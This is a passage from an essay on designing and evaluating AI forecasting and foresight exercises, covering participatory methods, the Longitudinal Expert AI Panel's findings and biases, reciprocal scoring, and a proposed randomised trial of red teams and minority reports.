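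A panel on AI in hospitals could ignore the question of when AI will outperform doctors and ask who is responsible when AI makes a mistake. The organisers still choose the topic, so a panel that thinks hospitals need nurses more than AI can say so in its report but can't make nursing the subject. A panel that aims for a joint report can also hide disagreement among its members.

Andy Stirling's multicriteria mapping keeps the participants separate. An interviewer shows each person a list of options for dealing with some problem. The person can add options, chooses the criteria for judging them, and scores each option twice on every criterion, once on pessimistic assumptions and once on optimistic ones. Finally the person gives each criterion a weight. The overall score of an option is

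R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + wₙsₙ

where s is the score on each criterion and the weights, w, add up to 1.

Suppose Omar is comparing two policies, licences for advanced AI and a public testing laboratory. He scores each policy from 0 to 100 on safety and affordability.

| | Safety | Affordability | Overall, with safety weighted 0.7 | Overall, with safety weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 70 to 90 | 20 to 40 | 55 to 75 | 35 to 55 |
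| Testing laboratory | 40 to 60 | 70 to 80 | 49 to 66 | 61 to 74 |

If Omar gives safety a weight of 0.7, licences look better, but the ranges overlap, so the order depends on how optimistic he is. With a weight of 0.3, the laboratory scores higher under every assumption. A report on fifty such interviews would explain which values and assumptions lead to each choice, rather than average the results. Stirling calls this "opening up" an appraisal, in contrast to "closing down" on one recommendation. The minister still has to make the decision, and may have preferred a recommendation.

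Sohail Inayatullah's causal layered analysis is a workshop method for examining how an issue is framed. Participants describe the issue at four levels: the public headlines (the "litany"), the systemic causes, the worldview behind them, and the underlying myth or metaphor. For the forecast "AGI by 2030", the headline is the date, and the causes might include investment and computing power. The worldview might be that intelligence is a single quantity that increases with computing power, and the metaphor might be a race. The group then changes a deeper level and works back up. If participants replaced the race with public infrastructure, they might ask who maintains AI and who has access to it, instead of who will get there first. The method is good at producing new questions, but it has no test for which worldview is more accurate, and a facilitator with strong views could easily steer it.

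All three designs begin with an invitation. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, distinguishes invited participation, in which an institution decides whom to ask and about what, from uninvited participation, in which people organise themselves and bring their own questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and titotal's critique of AI 2027 were both uninvited. Uninvited critics can challenge a premise that no organiser would have put up for discussion. But they tend to be people with the time, confidence and audience to publish, so they can't replace a broad panel.

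### What happened in AI exercises

The clearest AI case is a workshop on open-source AI, described in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-five people registered, including 41 from academia, 15 from civil society, 11 from industry and 7 from government. After a day of talks, they worked in groups of seven to nine. They imagined a world ten years from now that they would like to live in, planned actions to bring it about, and then wrote a research agenda.

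The groups largely agreed that a desirable world would have shared prosperity, democratic control of technology and environmental protection. They agreed much less about how to get there. One group listed both compulsory openness and closing systems where necessary to protect marginalised communities. Other proposals included legal protection for people who release open models, and liability for the same people if their models cause foreseeable harm. Smith, Patel and colleagues grouped these conflicts into four unresolved tensions: whether openness is an end or a means, whether releasing more models matters more than helping people use them, whether openness should be mandatory, and whether it is enough by itself.

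Smith, Patel and colleagues say that they deliberately did not pursue consensus, because doing so can suppress minority views, but also that they designed the workshop expecting participants to converge. Both may be true if they expected agreement without pressing for it. In that case, the failure to converge is better evidence of real disagreement than it would be in a workshop that set out to find disagreement. But the researchers inferred this disagreement mainly from incompatible proposals, not from open arguments, and they don't report how many people supported each side. The participants refused to name a single path to responsible openness, but they did not reject the premise that openness in AI is worth pursuing, and were unlikely to, given who was invited.

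In the Futures Wheel study by Fröhling and colleagues, seven senior specialists reviewed 85 risks that AI agents had generated for three speculative products and added 19 of their own. But the researchers had already picked the products, including a "griefbot", from a longlist of 13, and the specialists' task did not include choosing a more important one to study.

The Forecasting Research Institute amended how it reported a result after criticism in which an outsider, titotal, played an important part. Its expert panel had predicted what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23 percent. The report presented this as a 23 percent chance that rapid progress would occur. These can be very different. If every expert were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer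 would be 23 percent, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The institute restored the original wording after the criticism, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

The power to walk away can matter even when most people don't use it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes an event that FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, organised in October 2026. It says that "the rest of us" took part after assurances that the process was in good faith and not rigged to produce a particular outcome, which suggests that at least one person did not take part. The assurances were easy for the organisers to give, and they gave participants a standard to hold the organisers to.

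None of these cases involved randomly chosen citizens. A much stronger test would be a citizens' panel on AI that rewrote its brief and whose sponsor then acted on the new one.

### Does refusal leave anything to score?

A participant who rejects a forecasting question gives no probability, so organisers cannot calculate a Brier score. This creates a risk that critics avoid being proved wrong by never making predictions. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking anyone who rejects a question to make a different claim that others can check. For example, someone who denies that AGI is a single threshold could predict that in 2030 the best AI systems will outperform experts on one named test but do worse than an untrained adult on another.

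The organiser can also check whether the objections were right. Suppose participants flag 20 of 100 questions as badly framed. When the deadlines pass, the organiser can't determine the outcome for 12 of the 20 flagged questions and 8 of the other 80. Those failure rates, 60 and 10 percent, are good evidence that the objectors found real flaws in the questions.

Some forecasters may decline difficult questions just to protect their records. The organiser could remove this advantage by scoring each refusal as if the forecaster had given the panel's median. If the question proves impossible to settle, the organiser could cancel the score so that nobody is penalised for rejecting a defective question.

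### Vetoes and broken series

Letting any one participant stop an exercise is dangerous. If each member of a 50-person panel independently has a 2 percent chance of stopping it, the chance that someone does is 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A company that expected an embarrassing forecast could also block it with the help of one friendly member.

The rules can require more support for powers that affect more people. Any member might be free to decline a question, while adding an outcome could require three members, changing the agenda could require a majority, and stopping the exercise could require two-thirds. An early deadline for changing the question would also keep people from rewriting it once they see which way the answers are going.

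New wording also breaks the comparison with earlier results. AI Impacts can show that its respondents' forecast dates have moved since 2016 only because it kept asking the same questions. When it updated its definition of AI safety research in 2023, it gave some respondents the old version and others the new one, and found no significant difference in how much priority they thought the research should have. An organiser who accepts an amendment can likewise keep the old wording for a random half of the panel, which preserves the series and measures how much the amendment changes the answers.

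### Objections that organisers absorb

Organisers can also accept an objection without changing anything. The exercise then looks more open than it was, and the critic's name on the list of participants may lend it credibility. Narayanan's role advising a forecasting panel could be an example of this or of real influence, depending on whether the panel changes its questions because of his advice.

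Even a real change may be small. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, corrected its report but did not replace the question behind it. Smith, Patel and colleagues also point out that companies can benefit when a disagreement stays unresolved. Many degrees of openness have respectable arguments behind them, so a company can defend almost any release policy by choosing the argument that fits.

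Participants can protect themselves by asking for terms before they agree to take part. The organiser could promise to publish the original list of questions beside the final one, with every proposed change and the reason for accepting or rejecting it. Participants should also be able to remove their names after seeing the final report. Fazelpour and Fleisher note that organisers can lose relevant disagreement before discussion starts, through their choice of whom to consult. The record should therefore also include how many people declined the invitation and, if they are willing to explain, why.

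## How the designs are compared and evaluated

A panel that can rewrite its own question might win more trust than a fixed survey and still produce worse forecasts. Anyone comparing the two has to decide what counts as success, preferably before seeing the results.

### Seven outcomes to measure

| Outcome | How to measure it | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and calibration | Brier scores, and how often events given 20 percent happen | It covers only questions that have resolved |
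| Range of outcomes considered | Variety of scenarios, width of stated ranges | Absurd scenarios raise the score |
| Dissent retained | Share of first-round minority views that reach the final text with their reasons | People who changed their minds for good reasons look like lost dissent |
| Errors found | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones |
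| Decisions changed | Readers' choices before and after | A changed decision can be a worse one |
| Acceptance | Ratings of fairness by the people affected | People tend to like procedures that favour them |
| Cost | Money and hours | Volunteers' time looks free |

Suppose a panel's first round contains 12 minority views, and the holders of three of them later withdraw them and explain why. If the final text includes six of the other nine, along with the reasons for them, the panel has kept 67 percent of the dissent that was not withdrawn. Dividing by all 12 would give 50 percent and penalise the panel because some members changed their minds for stated reasons.

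Planting errors in a model can help estimate how many real ones reviewers missed. If reviewers catch six of ten planted errors and nine real ones, and the two kinds are equally hard to find, the model had about 15 real errors and reviewers missed about six.

A design can produce accurate forecasts that don't help people make decisions. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that the Good Judgment Project, a team in a series of US government forecasting tournaments, showed that ordinary people could match or beat experts in some fields. But the research didn't examine how well they explained their forecasts, and a policymaker may hesitate to act on an unexplained number from strangers.

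Sarma and colleagues give another reason why officials underuse forecasts. An official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. An organiser could ask planners, before and after they read a panel's report, to write down what would make them reconsider a plan, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research, and then count how many of these triggers changed.

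### The variety of a set of scenarios

Scenarios without probabilities have no Brier score, but an organiser can measure how much they differ. The first step is to list the main uncertainties and record each scenario's answer to each one. Then

V = average number of differences between two scenarios / number of uncertainties

Four scenarios might cover three uncertainties with two possible answers each: the speed of AI progress, control of the leading systems, and relations between the United States and China. If the scenarios combine both speeds with both kinds of control but all assume that the two countries compete, each pair differs on an average of 1.33 of the three uncertainties, so V is 0.44. If the scenarios vary all three, they can be chosen so that every pair differs on exactly two, which raises V to 0.67.

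Another measure is the share of possible pairs of answers that appear in the set. Three uncertainties give 12 pairs, such as fast progress with competing countries. The first set contains eight of them and the second contains all 12.

Both measures depend on which uncertainties are listed. If the planners add five uncertainties that neither set varies, V drops to 0.17 and 0.25. An uncertainty nobody thought of changes neither number, so someone outside the planning team should write the list.

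Adding a ridiculous scenario also raises V. Judges who don't know who wrote each scenario could remove the implausible ones, but they might remove the one that later comes true. A fairer but slower test is to wait a few years, list the events that surprised people, and count how many appeared in at least one scenario.

### Do scenarios widen people's ranges?

Scenario work should make people less sure of a single future. An experimenter could test this by giving half the participants scenarios and the other half a plain briefing with the same facts. Everyone would then state a range they think has a 50 percent chance of containing some quantity, with a 25 percent chance on each side. If the scenarios work, the scenario group's ranges should be wider.

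Wider ranges are not always better, since anyone can avoid being wrong by answering "between 0 and 100". An interval score corrects for this. For a 50 percent range from l to u, it is

(u − l) + 4 × (distance from the outcome to the range, if the outcome falls outside it)

and lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a range of 30 to 50 for a benchmark score and another gives 20 to 80. If the result is 40, they score 20 and 60. If it is 94, they score 196 and 116. When these are the only two possible results, the wider range is better on average only if the chance of the surprising one is above a third.

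Some exercises have aims other than widening ranges. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification of policy games by purpose: exploring how a system works, comparing conditions, finding new options, or judging players against a standard. A game meant to find new options should be judged on how many useful ones it produces. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily educational, so the natural measure is what players learned, but an evaluation of the players was still forthcoming.

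### When a more accurate panel misses what happens

Suppose that each year 20 forecasters estimate the chance that AI will pass each of ten new tests within the year. Eighteen always say 10 percent. The other two expect a sudden jump in ability and always say 60 percent, which makes the panel's mean forecast 15 percent. For four years, AI passes one test in ten. The panel's Brier score is 0.0925, and without the two outliers it would have been a slightly better 0.0900, so the organiser drops them.

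In the fifth year the jump happens and AI passes seven of the ten tests. The smaller panel scores 0.570, which is worse than the 0.5125 the original panel would have scored. In that one year it loses almost six times as much accuracy as it would have gained by leaving out the outliers over the previous four. Leaving them out also deprives the organiser of the two people who could have explained how a jump might happen.

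Dropping members can still be sensible. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. Weak members made the larger team much worse, which supports selecting members for skill but not removing them for disagreeing. An organiser can publish the selected group's forecast and still keep the others' scenarios and reasons in the report.

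Forecasters with similar overall accuracy can differ on particular topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated it more. Forecasters' record on AI questions is therefore relevant when choosing a panel to forecast AI.

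### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it roughly every month for several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

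Each survey has five or six questions, and respondents give reasons for their answers. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, superforecasters earn $1,000, and members of the public earn $8 per survey. Prizes for accuracy give respondents a reason to state what they believe. If everyone completed every survey, the fees would come to about $870,000 a year, not counting prizes and staff. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

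Panellists answer separately and don't debate, partly because debate had done little to settle disagreements in the 2022 tournament. This removes one source of dependence between their forecasts, but they all still read the same background information, which Murphy and colleagues acknowledge may make the forecasts correlated.

This could have happened on a question that asked respondents to forecast the share of US work hours in which people would use generative AI. Respondents saw a current figure of 2 percent, but a later version of the study that produced that figure implied about 4.1 percent. The bottom quarter of experts forecast 9 percent or less for 2030, and 9 percent is more than four times the figure they saw but little more than twice the revised one. Anyone who multiplied the 2 percent figure to get a forecast would have carried its error into the result, whatever they thought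 about AI.

Recruitment also affected who answered. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14 percent of those invited but 28 percent of respondents. For staff of leading AI laboratories, the shares were 18 percent and 8 percent. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to bring both groups closer to their shares of those invited, and the results barely changed. But weighting can't correct the results if the laboratory staff who replied think differently from those who didn't.

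### How widely the experts disagreed

| Question | Median expert | Middle half of the experts' central forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 9% to 30% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% |
| Growth in US white-collar jobs, January 2025 to December 2030 | 2% | −4% to 5% |

Murphy and colleagues also separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty by fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and pooling the distributions. Across all questions that allowed this analysis, disagreement accounted for 51 percent of the total variance and individual uncertainty for 49 percent.

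An organiser could use this split to detect lost dissent in a Delphi survey. If every expert moved halfway towards the mean and kept the same individual uncertainty, the variance from disagreement would fall to a quarter, and its share of the total variance would drop from 51 to about 21 percent. A drop like that without new evidence or better arguments would suggest that the experts were conforming.

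The pooled distribution shows the range of expert opinion well, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast. Suppose two forecasters each start by giving an event a 50 percent chance, then correctly raise that to 80 percent based on independent evidence. Someone with both pieces of evidence should put the chance at about 94 percent, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80 percent.

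Experts from different professions gave similar forecasts and mostly agreed with the superforecasters. The large disagreements were therefore mainly within professions. One expert called the panel's scenario of rapid progress "unhinged", while another saw a wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly. Recruiting equal numbers of economists and computer scientists does not necessarily balance the relevant views.

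The wording of the scenario question may also have limited the range of answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objects that respondents could choose only among slow, moderate and rapid progress. Someone who expected a different future had to pick the closest option, so the answers can't show how many people rejected all three.

### Forecasts that events overtook

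The Forecasting Research Institute's fourth survey, in late 2025, covered LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent results that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress.

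A reader pointed out in a comment that the jump was smaller than it looks. The set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of them had solved. The best single model's score therefore rose from 7 to 33 percent, but the share of problems solved by at least one model rose only from 20 to 33 percent.

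Later results point the same way, though. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), LEAP panel member Benjamin Todd compares several LEAP forecasts with events. This is his own tally, not an official accuracy report.

| Quantity | Forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
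| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's tests | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI | Most respondents: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The time-horizon forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026. METR published the 3.1-hour result while that survey was still open.

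An interim tally like this one tends to find underestimates. If someone forecasts a best score of 75 percent by 2030, a score of 94 percent in 2026 immediately proves the forecast too low, but nobody can prove that a forecast for 2030 is too high until that year. Some forecasts that now look reasonable may therefore turn out to be too high. Even so, a result 19 points above the forecast and more than three years early is hard to dismiss.

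Forecasters erred in both directions. Most expected AI to have no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Another group, the respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey, did better on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they were about right on benchmarks, underestimated revenue, and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says this survey tracks something like the AI 2027 view of the world.

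### A varied panel with a shared bias

LEAP has many of the features that pluralists recommend, including varied professions, separate answers, written reasons and published disagreement. Its median still seems to have been too low on AI capabilities. The spread of answers did not prevent this because most experts erred in the same direction. Only 23 percent of them had a central forecast of at least 90 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Even forecasters who expected faster progress could underestimate it in the short run. Todd expected 97 percent by 2030 but only 32 percent by the end of 2026.

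Todd blames his own errors partly on how he read benchmark scores. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Someone who expects scores to rise by the same number of points each year will underestimate them by a growing margin. An economist and a computer scientist who disagree about most other things could both make this mistake.

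Forecasting researchers disagree about what to do next. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, some experts regard the underestimates of recent years as a single correlated failure and expect forecasts to improve once progress returns to a more normal pace. Others suspect that the usual method of good forecasters, starting from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusting a little, works badly for AI.

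The first group has a point that the evidence is limited. The formula for the effective number of forecasters also applies to questions, so if errors on ten benchmark questions have an average correlation of 0.7, the ten count as only about 1.4 independent tests. An organiser who raised every forecast to fit the last two years might therefore overcorrect. But a single large failure still matters if it concerns the subject the panel was set up to forecast.

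Adding AI forecasters to the panel would probably not have solved the problem. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. By September AI seemed to have solved one, although mathematicians had not yet formally validated the result. Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't help much either. Researchers at the institute say the forecaster just raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what rapid progress would imply.

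A better response is to look for people who tend to err in the opposite direction. Murphy and colleagues present the panel as free from the financial incentives that may affect laboratory leaders' public statements. That is a good reason to survey independent experts, but not to ignore the leaders. Todd finds that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly so. An organiser can publish the leaders' forecasts separately, disclose their interests, and score their forecasts like everyone else's.

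Panellists can also update their forecasts. A group of 264 experts and superforecasters forecast the impact of AI by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a scale up to 10 on which 8 is comparable to electricity. The average expected impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About 15 percent of the group raised their forecasts by more than one point, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one point. Nobody can yet say whether these changes were too small.

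### Near-term questions as a substitute

The central difficulty is that a government choosing between forecasting designs this year can't wait 14 years to find out which one did best on the question about 2040. The usual substitute is to score the forecasters on questions that resolve within a year or two and give more weight to those who do well.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill lasts beyond a few months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 300 days is much shorter than the 14 years to 2040.

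The main objection is that near-term accuracy may not favour either side of a long-term dispute. Murphy and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2022 tournament that found no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term beliefs. Giving the best short-range forecasters more weight would therefore not have moved the long-range forecast in any particular direction, although they may still be better at long-range questions.

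LEAP's public sample gives a similar result. Murphy and colleagues split 832 people in half by their accuracy on 24 earlier questions. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on half of 68 forecasts about AI. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28 percent of the forecasts and more on 22 percent.

Organisers can choose near-term questions that are closer to the long-term dispute, but even the best crux in the institute's 2023 study was expected to remove little of the disagreement. Another option is to test forecasters in a game, where long-term outcomes arrive sooner. Researchers at the institute are doing this with AI forecasters in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see the range of outcomes. This avoids the long wait for results, but nobody knows whether a design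 that forecasts a game well would also forecast AI well.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring avoids waiting by scoring people on how well they predict another group's answer. An organiser divides the forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each group forecasts the long-range event, and each person's score is

(x − m)²

where x is that person's answer and m is the other group's median. Lower scores are better, and the organiser can calculate them the same day.

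Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another group's median rewards careful thinking if everyone expects the other group to be careful and unbiased. If you expect that median to equal the best estimate plus an error that averages zero, your best prediction of it is your own best estimate of the event, so you have an incentive to work that estimate out properly.

The objection to reciprocal scoring is that it also rewards people for copying a bias they expect others to have. Suppose a forecaster thinks a benchmark score will reach 33 percent but expects the other group's median to be 14. If the median is 14 and she answers 33, she is penalised (33 − 14)² = 361 points. If she answers 14, she gets a perfect score, even if the true result turns out to be 33. On a panel with a shared bias, reciprocal scoring would therefore reward the minority for hiding their disagreement.

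An organiser can reduce this problem by asking each forecaster for both her own estimate and her prediction of the other group's estimate. Only the prediction would affect her reciprocal score, so she could state her own view without losing points. But she would have no financial reason to think hard about that view.

Some LEAP questions use a related method that is less open to this objection. The institute will decide whether AGI has arrived by asking whether most panellists agree that it has. The forecaster still has to predict other people's opinions, but those people will have seen what AI systems can do by then, whereas the other group in reciprocal scoring knows no more about the future than the forecaster does.

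### A feasible trial

A researcher could test a red team and a minority report in the same trial by assigning groups of five forecasters at random to four conditions:

| | No minority report | Minority report |
|---|---|---|
| No red team | Version A | Version B |
| Red team | Version C | Version D |

Each group would first record separate forecasts on 40 AI questions that resolve within a year and write a forecast for 2040. Groups with a red team would then answer its criticism. The others would spend the same number of hours checking their own work, because otherwise the red team's effect might come only from the extra time. All groups would then revise their forecasts. Groups in versions B and D could attach dissenting views with reasons, while the others would publish one agreed text.

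The researcher would choose the outcome measures before the trial begins. For the red team, the main outcome could be the group's average Brier score on the 40 questions. For the minority report, the main outcome should be what readers learn, because writing down dissent after the forecasts are final can't change the forecasts' accuracy. Officials who hadn't taken part would each read one version of a report and describe the main ways its central forecast could be wrong. Markers who don't know which version each official read would check whether the answer included the scenario a minority raised in the first round.

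For a comparison of averages, the number of groups needed on each side is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Effect of the red team (d) | Groups needed in total | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 640 |
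| 0.3 | 356 | 1,780 |

If groups' average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations is an improvement of 0.02, for example from 0.18 to 0.16. With 128 groups, each of the four versions would have 32. The researcher would compare all 64 groups that had a red team with the 64 that didn't, and could test the minority report the same way without adding groups. Detecting an extra benefit of the same size from using both treatments together would take four times as many groups.

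The readers' test needs fewer people. About 90 readers in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 30 to 50 percent in the share who can describe the minority's scenario. Two readers for each of the 128 reports would give 128 in each group, which leaves some margin.

With two reviewers for each of the 64 red teams, the trial would involve 768 people besides the readers. Paying each of them for six hours at the rate LEAP pays the public, about $14 an hour, would cost roughly $63,000. At the hourly rate the median LEAP expert earns, the same hours would cost about $1 million. Experts are also scarce. All 339 in LEAP would make only 67 groups, enough to detect an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. It would be sensible to run the full trial with experienced generalists and a smaller one with experts.

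All the groups in the trial would answer the same questions in the same year, so a single surprise in AI could decide many of the answers, and adding more groups wouldn't fix this. A red team that always argued for faster progress would look excellent in a year like 2026 but poor in a year when progress stalled. The researcher should therefore choose questions on varied subjects, recruit red teams with opposing views, and repeat the trial in other years.

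### Comparisons still missing for AI

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI forecasters to work with or without a red team, or officials to read an AI forecast with or without a minority report. None seems to have directly compared a Delphi survey, a prediction market and an ordinary meeting on the same AI questions. Comparing the 2022 tournament, which encouraged debate, with LEAP, which has none, can't isolate the effect of debate because the participants, questions and dates also differ.

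There is even less evidence on how well foresight exercises work. A basic test would compare an AI scenario exercise with a briefing of the same length and measure whether the exercise did more to widen people's ranges and improve their interval scores. No such test seems to exist for AI, nor does one that compares a panel free to replace its question with a panel that must answer it.

The closest work under way concerns smaller features of a survey. Murphy and colleagues have tested whether the default values on the screen and the order of the options affect LEAP's forecasts, and they plan to vary the wording and order of the questions. The institute could use the same panel to test larger changes, for instance by showing a random half of the experts the strongest minority argument from the previous survey and then comparing the accuracy of the two halves' forecasts.
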